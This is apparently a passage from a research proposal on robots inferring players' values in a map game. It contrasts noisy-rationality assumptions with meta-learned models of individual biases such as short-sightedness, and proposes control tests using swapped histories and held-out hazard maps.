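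These two scores can differ widely. Suppose that, of 100 players, 50 value the nearer prize more and 50 value the farther one more. The farther prize is worth the walk to those who value it more, but 20 of them are too short-sighted to go for it. So 70 players go to the nearer prize and 30 to the farther one. If the players all repeat their choices on the same map, a robot that expects this predicts all 100 correctly. But if it assumes that people take the prize they value more, it chooses the wrong prize for 20 of them. A robot that recognised from the other maps which players were short-sighted could make the same predictions and choose correctly for all 100.

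The experimenters should compare the meta-learned robot with one that assumes noisy rationality, one that fits a separate β to each player, and one that assumes everyone has the average player's biases. If it doesn't beat the last of these, learning how players differ has added nothing useful. They should also repeat the test after swapping players' histories from earlier blocks and leaving the current block unchanged. Since the values change between blocks, those histories can help only by showing how a player plans. If the robot earns as many points with someone else's history, it hasn't learned anything useful about how that player decides.

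The experimenters should leave one kind of map out of training, such as the maps with hazards, to see how the robot responds to a mistake it hasn't seen before. It might become less certain about what the player wants, or it might confidently conclude that she wants to fall into holes.
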